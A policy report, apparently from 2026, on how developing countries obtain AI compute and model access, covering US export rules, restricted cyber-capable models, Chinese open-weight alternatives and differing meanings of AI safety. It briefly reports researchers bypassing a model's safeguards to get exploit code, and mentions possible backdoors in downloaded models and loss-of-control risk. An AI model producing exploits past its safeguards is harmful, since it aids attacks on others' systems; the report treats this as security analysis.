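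In Africa, private firms have moved first. Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced in March 2025 that it would install Nvidia chips in South Africa and later in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. This brings ownership closer to African users, but customers pay commercial prices, so a university without a research budget gains little unless someone else pays for its computing time. Shared African schemes, such as the Africa Green Compute Coalition, also risk paying for chips that sit idle, and would do better to sign up users before they commit to hardware.

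Governments also use subsidies to attract data centres. India has announced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud providers and data centre operators. Microsoft plans to spend $17.5 billion on data centres in India, fourteen times the size of the country's national AI programme. Tax breaks may not decide such investments. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that a year's delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its life, and concludes that quick permits and grid connections matter more than tax incentives. A tax holiday subsidises a building and some jobs, but the computing time goes to whoever rents it unless the contract reserves hours for local users.

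### American export rules

The United States can restrict sales of AI chips in much of the world because its companies, above all Nvidia, lead the market. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, released a new rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. BIS (2026) gave its purpose as stopping customers from getting around existing restrictions by using chips remotely, through data centres in third countries. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) sets out the main requirements:

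- Sellers need a licence to send advanced AI chips to three groups of countries on the bureau's lists. One group consists of countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.
- They now also need one for Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the bureau sees a risk that buyers there will pass chips on. The rule exempts qualifying buyers and users with headquarters or a parent company in the United States, if the seller reports the sale.
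- Anywhere in the world, sellers need a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies from embargoed countries.

The exemption in the second point favours foreign ownership. Amazon can fill a data centre in Malaysia or Brazil more easily than a local company can, even in the same location. Both countries are among the three main destinations for foreign data centre investment in the developing world.

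The third point affects how a cluster can keep its chips in use. The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. An African or Asian cluster of 1,000 H100s would exceed it by renting more than about 76 percent of its capacity to Chinese-owned firms. Without those customers, most of its chips might sit idle. Data centres that already serve such firms above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

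Chinese companies cannot avoid the rules by building abroad. The bureau said in guidance on 31 May 2026 that a firm with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country needs a licence for these chips wherever it operates (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026).

The United Arab Emirates had cloud regions but no AI chips for hire in the 2023 census. In July 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security gave the UAE government and approved companies access to advanced chips without a licence (BIS, 2026). India and most African countries are outside the restricted groups, so buyers there do not need a licence solely because of where they are.

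The November rule is interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027. It also formally withdrew most of a January 2025 rule that would have required licences worldwide, and that the Trump administration had declined to enforce since May 2025. A government planning a cluster today cannot be sure which rules will apply when it needs to replace the chips.

### Should a country own its compute?

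The argument for national compute has four premises:

1. AI will matter so much to public services and the economy that losing it would do serious harm.
2. A country that relies on foreign providers could lose access, or keep it only on bad terms.
3. Owning chips at home would largely remove that danger.
4. The country can afford them, and no cheaper option would protect it as well.

Hardly anyone in this debate rejects the claim that AI matters. The World Bank's chief economist, Indermit Gill, calls it a "lifeline" for developing economies in Premier Media's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth*. The danger of losing access is real as well, since Washington changed the terms for Malaysia and Brazil within four days. (Developers can also withdraw models, which is a separate risk.)

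Owning chips reduces the danger but does not remove it. A chip that is already in the country keeps running after relations sour, but its replacement still has to come from abroad. The November rule also covers later transfers within a country and changes of use, even if the current holder took no part in the original purchase. If a ministry buys American chips and later rents them to a Chinese-owned firm, American law may therefore still apply to the chips.

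In *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, an article for the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, Grigorian (2026) argues that governments in much of the developing world have little room for expensive AI industrial policies because public debt is already high. They also often measure the full cost of these policies poorly. He recommends that they focus on adopting AI instead, by improving governance and creating conditions in which businesses can use it productively.

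*AI's Political Impact*, a chapter of the World Bank's development report for 2026, calls AI sovereignty a potential "development trap". AI gets cheaper with scale, so each country that builds its own system gives up some of that saving, and small countries lose the most. There is also a political risk, because a company can move its data centre elsewhere when residents object, as they have in the Malaysian state of Johor, but a government that has staked its sovereignty on the project cannot. The chapter favours a middle path of several suppliers, open models and joint bargaining with other countries.

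Adoption also rests on a weak assumption, that affordable AI will remain available. The World Bank acknowledges in its *World Development Report 2026* (2026) that this may change. The share of notable new models that are open has fallen since 2020, and geopolitics could cut off other parts of the supply. Adopters also need reliable electricity and trained staff, so the cheaper option is not available everywhere.

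Proenca (2026), in *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI*, goes further in favour of ownership. He argues that if AI and robots come to drive growth, their owners will get rich, so poor countries should help their firms acquire as many AI-enhanced machines as they can. He assumes AI this powerful rather than predicting it. His argument gives little support to a state-owned chip cluster, because it concerns productive machines in firms, and these could be robots in a factory that rents its computing from abroad. It is broadly compatible with Grigorian's emphasis on business.

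Most developing countries cannot afford a large national cluster, and the case for building one would be doubtful even if they could. CSIS's *From Divide to Delivery* recommends that the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund make AI infrastructure a core part of what they finance. That would help with the cost, but it would not put idle computing time to use or end the reliance on foreign chips.

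A much smaller purchase is easier to defend. Some work, such as a tax office's analysis of its own records, should not be interrupted or sent abroad, and a government could run it at home on an open-weight model. At the invented example's rate of $20,000 per chip per year, fifty chips would cost $1 million a year. Fifty H100s have enough memory for a model as large as Kimi K3, and leaving them idle half the time would waste little of the budget.

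## Access to models: who can withdraw it

A government with fifty chips still needs a model to run on them. Most developing countries use models that someone abroad can withdraw, and how easily depends on the kind of access. The table lists the easiest kind to withdraw first.

| Kind of access | Who can end it | What the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Gated access, for approved users only | The developer or its government | Nothing |
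| A paid online service | The developer, its government or a cloud company that resells the model | Its own data and software |
| An open-weight model on rented chips | The cloud company or its government | The model, which it can move to another host |
| An open-weight model on its own chips | Nobody abroad, until the chips need replacing | The model and the machines |
| A model trained at home | Nobody abroad, until the chips need replacing | The model, the machines and the skill to make the next version |

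The ranking covers only withdrawal. The most capable models are in the first two rows, so a country that wants to be safe from cut-offs usually has to accept a weaker model. Between April and July 2026, users in developing countries saw how access to the models in those two rows works in practice.

### Mythos Preview and its approved users

In early April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Such a model can help attackers break into systems as well as help defenders repair them, so Anthropic kept it off the market and gave it to about 50 organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. According to Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026), twelve were named partners, mainly American technology companies and banks, and the rest were unnamed.

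No organisation in a developing country was publicly on the list of those with access, although banks in these countries run on the same operating systems as American banks. On 23 April India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called an emergency meeting with the central bank and the national payments company, and told banks to share information on threats in real time. In May a Singaporean minister, Tan Kiat How, told parliament that the government had no direct access and should not "assume that we will always have early access to every frontier model". The think tank ORF Middle East describes both reactions. It also reports that the White House blocked Anthropic's plan to raise the number of organisations with access to 120, citing national security and a shortage of compute.

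South African banks also went on high alert, according to the local outlet TechCentral. In May Anthropic agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities that includes South Africa's. Regulators can learn from a briefing what kind of attack to expect, but banks need access to the model to scan their own code with it.

On 2 June Anthropic gave about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, access to its Mythos model. The Financial Times' *Anthropic to expand Mythos access to more than 15 countries* named fourteen of them, of which India was the only developing country. Six days later, Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) described the Indian users as a small number of undisclosed organisations.

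Anthropic explained in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it favours big countries and the makers of widely used software. An attack on a power company in Fiji could not affect nearly that many people, though the company does benefit indirectly if a partner repairs software that it also uses.

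### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to any paying customer. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was released only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) called the order the first export control to target specific AI models. Earlier controls had targeted chips and chipmaking equipment. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to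 Fable 5* (2026).

The government acted after it learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code that exploited a flaw. Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tested could produce the same exploit, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but if the result is right, the order denied foreign customers a capability that an attacker could have downloaded elsewhere.

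Access came back in stages. On 26 June the US government let more than 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required" for either Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

| Period in 2026 | Developing countries with a restricted Mythos model | Developing countries with Fable 5 |
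|---|---|---|
| April to 1 June | None publicly named | Not yet released |
| 2 to 8 June | India, for Mythos Preview | Not yet released |
| 9 to 12 June | None publicly named for Mythos 5 | All those where Anthropic sells |
| 12 to 30 June | None for Mythos 5 | None |
| Early July | None publicly named for Mythos 5; India was asking for it | All those where Anthropic sells |

In July it was unclear what was limiting India's access to Mythos 5. Gupta (2026), in *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, reported that Washington had kept its export restrictions on the model, but Lutnick's letter contradicts this. The remaining obstacle was probably the list of approved partners, which Anthropic was still extending in coordination with the US government. The result was the same for the Indian IT ministry, except that under a formal licence rule a country at least knows what it has to apply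 for.

### The rules since July

An ordinary customer in a developing country can again use Anthropic's best public model, which has since reached version 5.2. When the company announced that version in November 2026, it also let organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2. The export rule that BIS issued the same month does not cover models.

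But the Commerce Department withdrew only the order and could issue another. American policy on new models is also partly informal. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved customers in June because the government had asked it to. An executive order of 2 June invites developers to show their most capable models to the US government before anyone else. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that a classified threshold determines which models the order covers, so outsiders cannot see the criteria. Companies' own partner lists are not much easier to get onto. The newsletter enamara checked OpenAI's published list of partners for its restricted security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and found Western consultancies and American security firms but no African company.

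India responded by preparing to manage without Mythos. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at its IT ministry, said his staff were testing critical government code with other models, which he put at 60 to 70 percent as capable as Mythos, though he didn't say how he had measured this. The lawyer Nikhil Narendran told Gupta that India should ask for the treatment that American allies get, or at least for a transparent framework. India might well get that, but Kenya probably would not, and a system of tiers would then leave the poorer countries with fewer partners to join them in complaining.

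Yasmine Abdillahi, writing for the Atlantic Council, wants African governments to negotiate as a bloc through the African Union. She cites the 1990s, when the United States classified strong encryption as a munition and its companies sold weakened security products abroad. The European Union secured better terms for its members, and African states benefited only later. She argues that only bargaining will work quickly enough, since building AI capacity on the continent could take five to ten years.

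Europe's recent experience partly supports Abdillahi. EU officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to discuss Mythos, and the bloc's cybersecurity agency was on the list a week later. But the EU is a rich market, and its AI law lets it demand access to models for evaluation. The African Union has neither advantage. Abdillahi concedes that the Union may be slow, and the June shutdown lasted only nineteen days. A standing agreement on notice periods and the order in which access is restored would be more useful than negotiating after the next cut-off.

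### A health ministry's advice line

Suppose a health ministry runs an advice line on which an AI model answers 20,000 questions a day about pregnancy, malaria and medicines, and the US government suspends the model for two weeks. The advice line is invented but plausible. Rwanda has a non-binding agreement with Anthropic that, according to Tech Policy Press, includes support for its health ministry's campaigns against cervical cancer and malaria.

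If the ministry relied on gated access, the line would stop answering and may not resume after the two weeks, because approved users do not all regain access at once. In June, American users regained it first. Few ministries would use a restricted security model to answer questions about malaria, though, so the more realistic loss is that their technicians could no longer check the line's software for flaws.

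If the line runs on a paid online service, it stops the same evening. In June the ministry could have switched to an older Claude model, since Anthropic left those running. But a different model may give different answers about doses, so someone has to test it before patients rely on it. Testing a substitute in advance limits the interruption to perhaps an hour and spares the ministry from choosing between closing the line and running an untested model. Preferably, the substitute comes from another company in another country, because the next order might cover everything a developer sells.

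Hosting a closed model locally would not protect access to it. Anthropic now serves Indian customers from Amazon's data centres in India (Lakshmi T, 2026, in *Explained*), but American export law generally applies to the technology and the company wherever the server is, as the Atlantic Council article points out.

A ministry that runs an open-weight model on rented chips can keep using it after the developer withdraws it, because the ministry has its own copy. But it still depends on the cloud company. If the US government orders that company to cut off foreign customers, the ministry has to load its copy onto another provider's machines. That might take a day with good preparation and most of two weeks without it.

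If the ministry runs the model on its own chips, the line keeps working for callers throughout the suspension. But the ministry then has to deal with power cuts, broken cooling and the resignation of its only qualified engineer. A server room that works 96 percent of the time is down for about fifteen days a year, slightly longer than the suspension.

A model trained domestically performs no better in those two weeks than a downloaded one. Domestic training becomes an advantage years later, if foreign developers stop publishing weights and the ministry needs a newer model.

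For a short suspension, then, a tested substitute is the cheapest protection. Owning chips makes more sense against a long one.

### Why Chinese open-weight models became the alternative

A substitute for US models has to be good enough, cheap and hard for Washington to cut off. Chinese open-weight models met all three conditions in 2026. On 24 April, DeepSeek released two versions of its V4 model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell them. It charged about a seventh of what Anthropic charged for Claude Opus 4.7, then one of Anthropic's leading public models. US government testers estimated that V4 was about eight months behind the leading US models. ORF Middle East argues that such a lag hardly matters to most businesses, because their work doesn't need the best model.

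The lag matters more in computer security, where a defender may face an attacker with a better model. According to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026), Chinese open models were beginning to match those of the big American laboratories in this field too. RUSI is more cautious and holds that closed models keep their lead in the hardest part, reasoning about how to exploit a flaw. The April figure of eight months describes one release and may not apply to open models that have appeared since, such as Kimi K3.

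Most of the evidence on the uptake of Chinese models comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models through one account. Chinese models handled more than 45 percent of its traffic in April 2026, up from under 2 percent in October 2024. Lakshmi T reports that during the June shutdown they took the top four places on OpenRouter, and one start-up, Lindy, moved all its Claude traffic to DeepSeek.

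These numbers probably overstate the shift, because OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch models and its data exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, though they also exclude everyone who runs a downloaded model privately. The data don't show how much of the traffic comes from developing countries, where there are only scattered signs of a shift. Indian companies were considering the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Qwen in July, and Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America, which fits China's wider diplomacy.

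Someone who uses DeepSeek through an online service is also in the second row of the table. They are better off than a Claude customer only because other companies can host the same model.

### The case for open weights, and the objections

Cost is the simplest argument for an open model. Anthropic launched Fable 5 at $10 per million tokens (fragments of words) that the model reads and $50 per million that it writes. If each question to the advice line takes 1,000 tokens to read and 300 to answer, the 20,000 daily questions cost $200 a day to read and $300 to answer, or $182,500 a year in total. A hosted open model at a seventh of the price would cost about $26,000 a year.

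Running the model at home on an eight-chip server costs $160,000 a year, at the earlier compute example's rate of $20,000 per chip. That is hardly less than the Fable bill. The big saving comes from cheap hosting, so a ministry that buys its own machines for safety gives up most of it.

A better reason for the ministry to hold the weights is that it can retrain the model on its own treatment guidelines and on past questions in local languages, and keep the retrained model on its own machines. Anthropic's customers can give Claude instructions and documents, but they cannot take a retrained version elsewhere.

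The third argument is that nobody can cut off a ministry's own copy of an open-weight model. This is true, but later models could still be withheld. The Chinese government also intervenes in its AI industry, and in April 2026 it ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up that had moved from Beijing to Singapore. If the government told Chinese developers to stop publishing weights, a ministry could keep the model it had but would fall further behind each year.

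A downloaded copy protects the ministry from a cut-off, but the developer cannot recall it. When Anthropic learned of the Amazon technique, it trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99 percent of cases for all of Fable 5's users. Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, cannot do that for copies on other people's machines. If a downloaded model gives dangerous advice on drug doses, each ministry that uses it has to discover the problem and repair its own copy. A ministry can also put its own filter in front of the model and update that filter.

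Criminals who run published weights will leave the filter out, which is the most serious objection to publishing powerful weights at all. It is a much weaker objection to using weights that are already public, because a country that refuses to download them gives up the benefit without reducing the danger.

ORF Middle East also warns that safeguards vary between developers and that a downloaded model could contain a hidden backdoor. Abdillahi adds that Chinese models carry content controls that suit the state. A ministry that holds the weights can look for such faults and try to remove them with further training. But a small ministry may have no one who can do this, which is a good argument for neighbouring countries to share the work.

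Finally, open models still need chips, and the United States controls the supply of most of them. It may also come to oppose the models themselves. Jaspreet Bindra, an Indian AI consultant, told Gupta that the United States could read their wide adoption as a geopolitical signal, and the precedent would be its campaign against Huawei's telecoms equipment. A country that adopted open models in case it lost Claude could then lose something else as a result, such as easy access to Nvidia chips.

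There is a good case for using an open model for the advice line, but a weaker one for a central bank's cyberdefence, where 60 to 70 percent of Mythos's capability may not be enough.

### National and regional models

Several developing regions are working on their own models. RUSI lists LatAm-GPT in Latin America, SEA-LION in Southeast Asia, UlizaLlama in Africa, Sarvam in South Asia and Falcon in the Middle East. Chile's then president, Gabriel Boric, announced LatAm-GPT in February 2026. The project has links to the region's first supercomputing centre.

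Most such models depend partly on foreign technology or funding. Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and UlizaLlama is a Swahili adaptation of Meta's Llama. Hilda Barasa of the Tony Blair Institute told iAfrica that several open-source AI projects in Africa receive grants from Meta and run on Google's cloud. In the ranking, those projects belong with open-weight models on rented chips, since an American order to cloud companies could stop them too.

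It still makes sense for a region to retrain an existing model rather than train a new one, because retraining needs far less computing. No regional project can afford to train a leading model, and a model that a region trains once will seem outdated within a year or two.

The better argument for a regional model is its data. The institutions behind LatAm-GPT know what text went into it and on what terms. They can also include court rulings, school books and local history that foreign developers never collected. Other builders could use the same data to adapt whichever open model is best at the time, so the data may stay useful longer than the model. The case for continuing to fund LatAm-GPT as a model depends on whether it answers people in Bolivia or Chile better than a version of Qwen retrained on the same text.

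## What AI safety means to developing countries

Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos models because attackers might use them, and India asked for access to help protect the banks and ministries that might be attacked. Both were concerned with safety, but "AI safety" has at least four meanings in these debates, and each calls for different people to act.

| What safety prevents | An example | Who can prevent it |
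|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over advanced AI | A system pursues aims of its own, and its developer cannot stop it | Mainly the developer and its government |
| Misuse | A criminal clones a relative's voice and asks for mobile money | Developers, police, banks and phone companies |
| Failure in ordinary use | A diagnostic tool that learned from European patients misses an illness in Ghana | Whoever buys, tests and installs the tool |
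| Wider social and environmental harm | A chatbot replaces call-centre workers, or old servers pile up at a dump | Governments, through labour, energy and waste policy |

The government of a country without AI developers can do a lot on its own about faulty tools and wider harm, less about misuse, and almost nothing directly about loss of control. This is probably one reason officials from developing countries seldom mean loss of control when they talk about safety.

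### Who means what

The first AI Safety Summit, in 2023, was about frontier models, and its British hosts worried mainly about loss of control and the most serious misuse. The emphasis had changed by the New Delhi summit of February 2026, which announced a shift from AI safety to AI for development, as National Herald's critical commentary *Is India ready for AI?* (2026) notes. Construction World's *More Countries Join New Delhi Declaration On AI Impact* (2026) describes the summit's declaration as a framework for dealing with the social and economic effects of advanced AI.

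India's safety research is mostly about failures in ordinary use. In a reply recorded by the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of India's parliament, the government listed the themes of the projects it had selected, including bias, privacy, explainable AI and tools for auditing algorithms. Another theme, machine unlearning, which removes particular knowledge from a trained model, could also help against misuse. None of the themes is about controlling advanced AI. Kenya has given priority to children, and is working on a safety declaration with Australia, Britain and other countries, according to Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026).

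The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by a Chinese-led team that included a Cambridge researcher, covers all four meanings and warns of a possible threat to human survival. It also says that advanced countries concentrate on frontier breakthroughs and security risks, while developing countries want access, skills and local uses. The report opposes export controls, which is China's official position, so its account of this divide is not neutral, but the Indian and Kenyan examples fit that account.

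People can seem to agree about AI safety while meaning different things by it. On the New Delhi panel where he presented ASEAN's AI Safety Network, Malaysia's minister named online fraud, scams and deepfakes as the immediate risks. Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, spoke instead of a "cutthroat race" to build machines smarter than their makers, according to Digital Watch. Osama Manzar, who runs an Indian charity for digital inclusion, wanted safety to mean "saving people from AI", much as road safety protects people from cars.

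Tallinn and Mathias Cormann, the head of the OECD, both called for slowing down. Cormann wanted occasional pauses to test and audit systems so that the public can trust them. Tallinn wanted companies to hold back until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence is safe, which could take many years. A government could easily support Cormann's proposal and reject Tallinn's. *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards* (2026), an Indian government page from NeGD, presented the same session as about how developing economies can stop being "rule-takers", which has more to do with power than danger.

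### An African agenda for AI safety

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest statement of what AI safety means in a developing region. Written by 25 researchers, most of them at African institutions, it defines safety broadly, to cover significant threats from AI to the security of people and the environment. It takes three groups of risk from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned after the first AI safety summit.

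Developing countries count misuse of AI by governments, as well as by criminals, as malicious use. Police in Uganda said facial recognition cameras had helped them arrest more than 836 suspects, and activists there fear the police will also use the cameras against the opposition. During Kenya's 2022 election, AI-altered audio clips spread false stories and inflamed ethnic tension. Fraudsters in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and ask for mobile money.

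Malfunctions come largely from models trained on American and European data. A 2018 test found that commercial face-analysis software made errors on 0.8 percent of light-skinned men and 34.7 percent of dark-skinned women. Meta's moderation software was found to have wrongly flagged posts in the Middle East and North Africa 77 percent of the time in 2020. During the Tigray war in Ethiopia, the company's moderation instead missed hate speech.

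The systemic risks are to jobs and the environment. The telecoms company MTN has introduced a chatbot to answer customer questions that call-centre staff used to handle. Outsourced office work, which brings Ghana about $200 million, is also at risk. New chips make old hardware obsolete sooner. The Agbogbloshie dump in Accra takes in an estimated 15,000 tons of electronic waste, and only 11 African countries have a national law or policy on such waste.

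Some of this evidence shows that African institutions are vulnerable but does not involve AI: the alleged spying through cameras at the African Union's headquarters, and the rumours that led people to attack health workers during Ebola outbreaks. One heading mentions "loss of control", but the text under it is about drones, mercenaries and terrorists who might capture AI-enabled weapons. A government that followed this agenda would be better prepared for scams and waste than for an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

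Segun and colleagues measure what African countries do about AI safety with the Global Index on Responsible AI, which the lead researchers' own centre produces. The index covers official frameworks, government actions and work by others, such as universities, on the "safety, accuracy and reliability" of AI. Only 11 of the 41 African countries assessed, or 26.8 percent, had evidence of any of these. Only Kenya had all three, and its official framework was a passage in a digital plan that called for a future AI strategy to ensure safety.

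The index's data end in November 2023, the month of the first safety summit, so the figure has probably risen since. The African Union's strategy came later and lists technical safety standards among its 15 areas of action. Countries can also build on existing laws, as 36 have data protection laws and 39 have laws on cybersecurity or cybercrime. But the index's standard was so low that conditions in the 11 countries may have been little better than in the other 30.

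The agenda has five proposals:

- Governments should base AI policy on human rights, starting with the people most exposed to harm.
- An African AI Safety Institute should test local models, study risks and obtain enough computing power to evaluate frontier models.
- Schools, online courses and public campaigns should teach people about AI and its risks.
- An early warning system should detect deepfakes and coordinated disinformation as they spread, with benchmarks in at least 25 African languages.
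- The African Union should hold a yearly safety forum for at least ten years, which would also bargain with technology companies on its members' behalf.

Segun and colleagues don't estimate the cost of any of these proposals, which makes it hard to say which should come first. The early warning system also conflicts with their own account of the risks. It would monitor social media, private messaging and radio, and the authorities would act on its alerts, yet the researchers point out that many African leaders have no record of tolerating opposition. Under such leaders, the authorities could use the system to find dissidents as easily as deepfakes. It would be safer if journalists and universities ran it and had no power to remove content.

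### Is frontier risk a rich-country concern?

Some people make a reasonable case that developing countries should leave frontier risk to others. They argue that present harms are more urgent, that developing countries cannot influence the frontier laboratories, and that safety rules slow down development that poor people badly need.

The claim about urgency is true of a ministry's budget for this year, but it wrongly implies that frontier risk is remote from poor countries. Their weak institutions leave them more exposed to several parts of it. Suppose two countries each have a 5 percent chance per year of a cyberattack that stops all electronic payments. If one has enough engineers to restore service in two days and the other needs twenty, the expected loss is a tenth of a day per year in the first and a full day in the second. Kenya, where much of the economy runs on phone payments, recorded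 about 840 million cyber threats in the last three months of 2024, though such counts usually include many automated probes that fail.

A disease designed with the help of AI would probably do the most damage in places with few clinics and poor sanitation. Vaccines may also arrive late there, as they did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

Seizures of power are the least discussed of these dangers. A would-be dictator has always needed soldiers, clerks and informers, some of whom might refuse to help. AI that handles surveillance and propaganda reduces that need, and weak courts and newspapers are less able to stop whoever controls it. Foreign companies can help too. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei technicians had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. A developer can sell to such a government without breaking any law in its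 own country.

Poverty gives some protection from cyberattacks, because a village that deals in cash loses little when the banks' computers fail, and criminals usually prefer richer targets. The most exposed countries are those that have put money, records and power grids online faster than they have trained people to defend these systems.

A single developing country has very little influence over a frontier laboratory. Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic in September 2026, days after the company had named Kenya in a report on threats. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a framework for cooperation on responsible AI, research and applications, which falls well short of the power to veto a dangerous release. Tallinn correctly told the New Delhi panel that the rest of the world together has more people and economic power than the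 leading AI countries, but the BRICS members have not even agreed on a common AI budget.

A country can have reason to care about a danger it cannot prevent. Fiji contributes little to the world's carbon emissions, but it still prepares for cyclones and speaks at climate talks. Staying away from AI safety talks also further reduces a country's influence. *Bridging the International AI Governance Divide*, by Podar, Baffour and other young activists from eight developing countries and the United States, suggests three reasons why governments may have missed the early safety summits: they were not invited, they lacked the capacity to contribute, or they had no interest in an agenda that neglected their concerns. Governments that stayed away because of the agenda had more reason to attend and change it.

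Whether safety rules slow development depends on who has to follow them. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, told the New Delhi panel how much testing it took to learn how far other aircraft should stay from the wake of an A380, the largest passenger jet. The work was slow, but it let the plane fly safely. Podar and colleagues note that weak environmental laws attracted rich countries' toxic waste in the 1980s and 1990s, until the Basel Convention restricted the trade. Both comparisons are sensible, but neither can be used to estimate what an AI rule would cost.

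A rule that makes an American developer test its model does very little harm to a start-up in Nairobi unless the rule delays a useful model for months or restricts the model to favoured countries. In those cases, the complaint that safety rules hold back development is justified. Developing countries' own rules also take up the time of scarce officials.

All this supports spending most of a poor country's safety budget on countering fraud, faulty tools and cyberattacks. It does not justify leaving loss of control over AI out of diplomacy, because a country with no frontier laboratory gives up little by asking for limits on other countries' laboratories. The main drawback would be a longer wait for the benefits of the next models.

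### When withholding a model protects

Sangbu Kim, a World Bank vice president, told the same panel a parable about merchants who sell a spear that can pierce anything and a shield that nothing can pierce. A model that finds flaws in software can be used for both attack and defence, so keeping it from a country may protect that country or leave it defenceless, depending largely on timing.

Suppose a developer finishes such a model today, and a comparable one that anybody can download appears eight months later, which was the American estimate of DeepSeek's lag in April 2026. A bank in a developing country needs four months with either model to find and repair the flaws in its own software. Attackers can use whatever is public. (The four months are invented.)

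| What the developer does | The bank finishes repairs | Time that the bank is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Releases the model to everyone today | Month 4 | 4 months |
| Withholds it, but gives it to the bank today | Month 4 | None |
| Withholds it, but gives it to the bank in month 4 | Month 8 | None |
| Withholds it from the bank throughout | Month 12 | 4 months |

Withholding the model only postpones the four dangerous months for a bank outside the programme. The delay still has some value, because approved companies can use it to repair shared software. But those companies are unlikely to repair a tax system that a local contractor wrote for one African ministry. The organisations that most need access may therefore be those with unusual software of their own, even if an attack on them would affect few people.

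Giving the model to everyone who asks would defeat the purpose, because each new user adds another place it could leak from. Instead, a national computer emergency team could have access and use the model to scan the code of many banks and ministries. Several African countries already have such teams. Kim made the related suggestion that developing countries work with the specialists whom big technology companies employ to attack their own systems. But a cut-off by nationality, such as the American order of June 2026, applies to an emergency team in Nairobi just as it does to any other foreigner.

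The balance between access and safety is different for biological weapons. Clinics have little use for instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, and a country cannot make its population immune in four months. Withholding such instructions protects countries with and without access, provided that genuine vaccine researchers can still get help.

Publishing a model's weights makes the conflict harder to manage, because the developer cannot give them to defenders without also making them available to criminals. By late 2023, a monitoring group that Segun and colleagues cite had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorists and violent extremists.

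### Safety institutes and what they can do

The international network of AI safety institutes, founded in November 2024, has ten members according to Britain's institute (UK AISI, 2026): Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Kenya is the only African member and the only poor one. Singapore belongs to the Group of 77 but is richer than most of Europe.

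In December 2025 the network removed the word "safety" from its name. According to the UK government, it is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. UK AISI says the network's purpose is to build recognised ways of measuring what advanced AI can do. These measurements help address misuse and loss of control, but are much less useful for concerns about call-centre jobs or electronic waste.

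Kenya also has to work with far better equipped members of the network. The American centre, part of the standards agency NIST, reported that the network's early consensus on testing reflected many of the centre's own efforts, and said it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" there (NIST, 2026). Kenya joined through its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, and in 2025 it was still the only member without a dedicated institute. Membership lets Kenyan officials learn methods early and object to them. They would need more computing power to run large tests on frontier models, and Segun and colleagues point out that African groups generally lack it.

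India has an institute but is not on the network's list of members. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025) announced the institute in January 2025 as a hub, with universities and companies as the "spokes" that carry out projects. This keeps starting costs low because partners supply much of the staff, but it may leave the hub with few people who can test a new model at short notice. In March 2026, the government magazine New India Samachar (2026) was still describing tools and frameworks under development.

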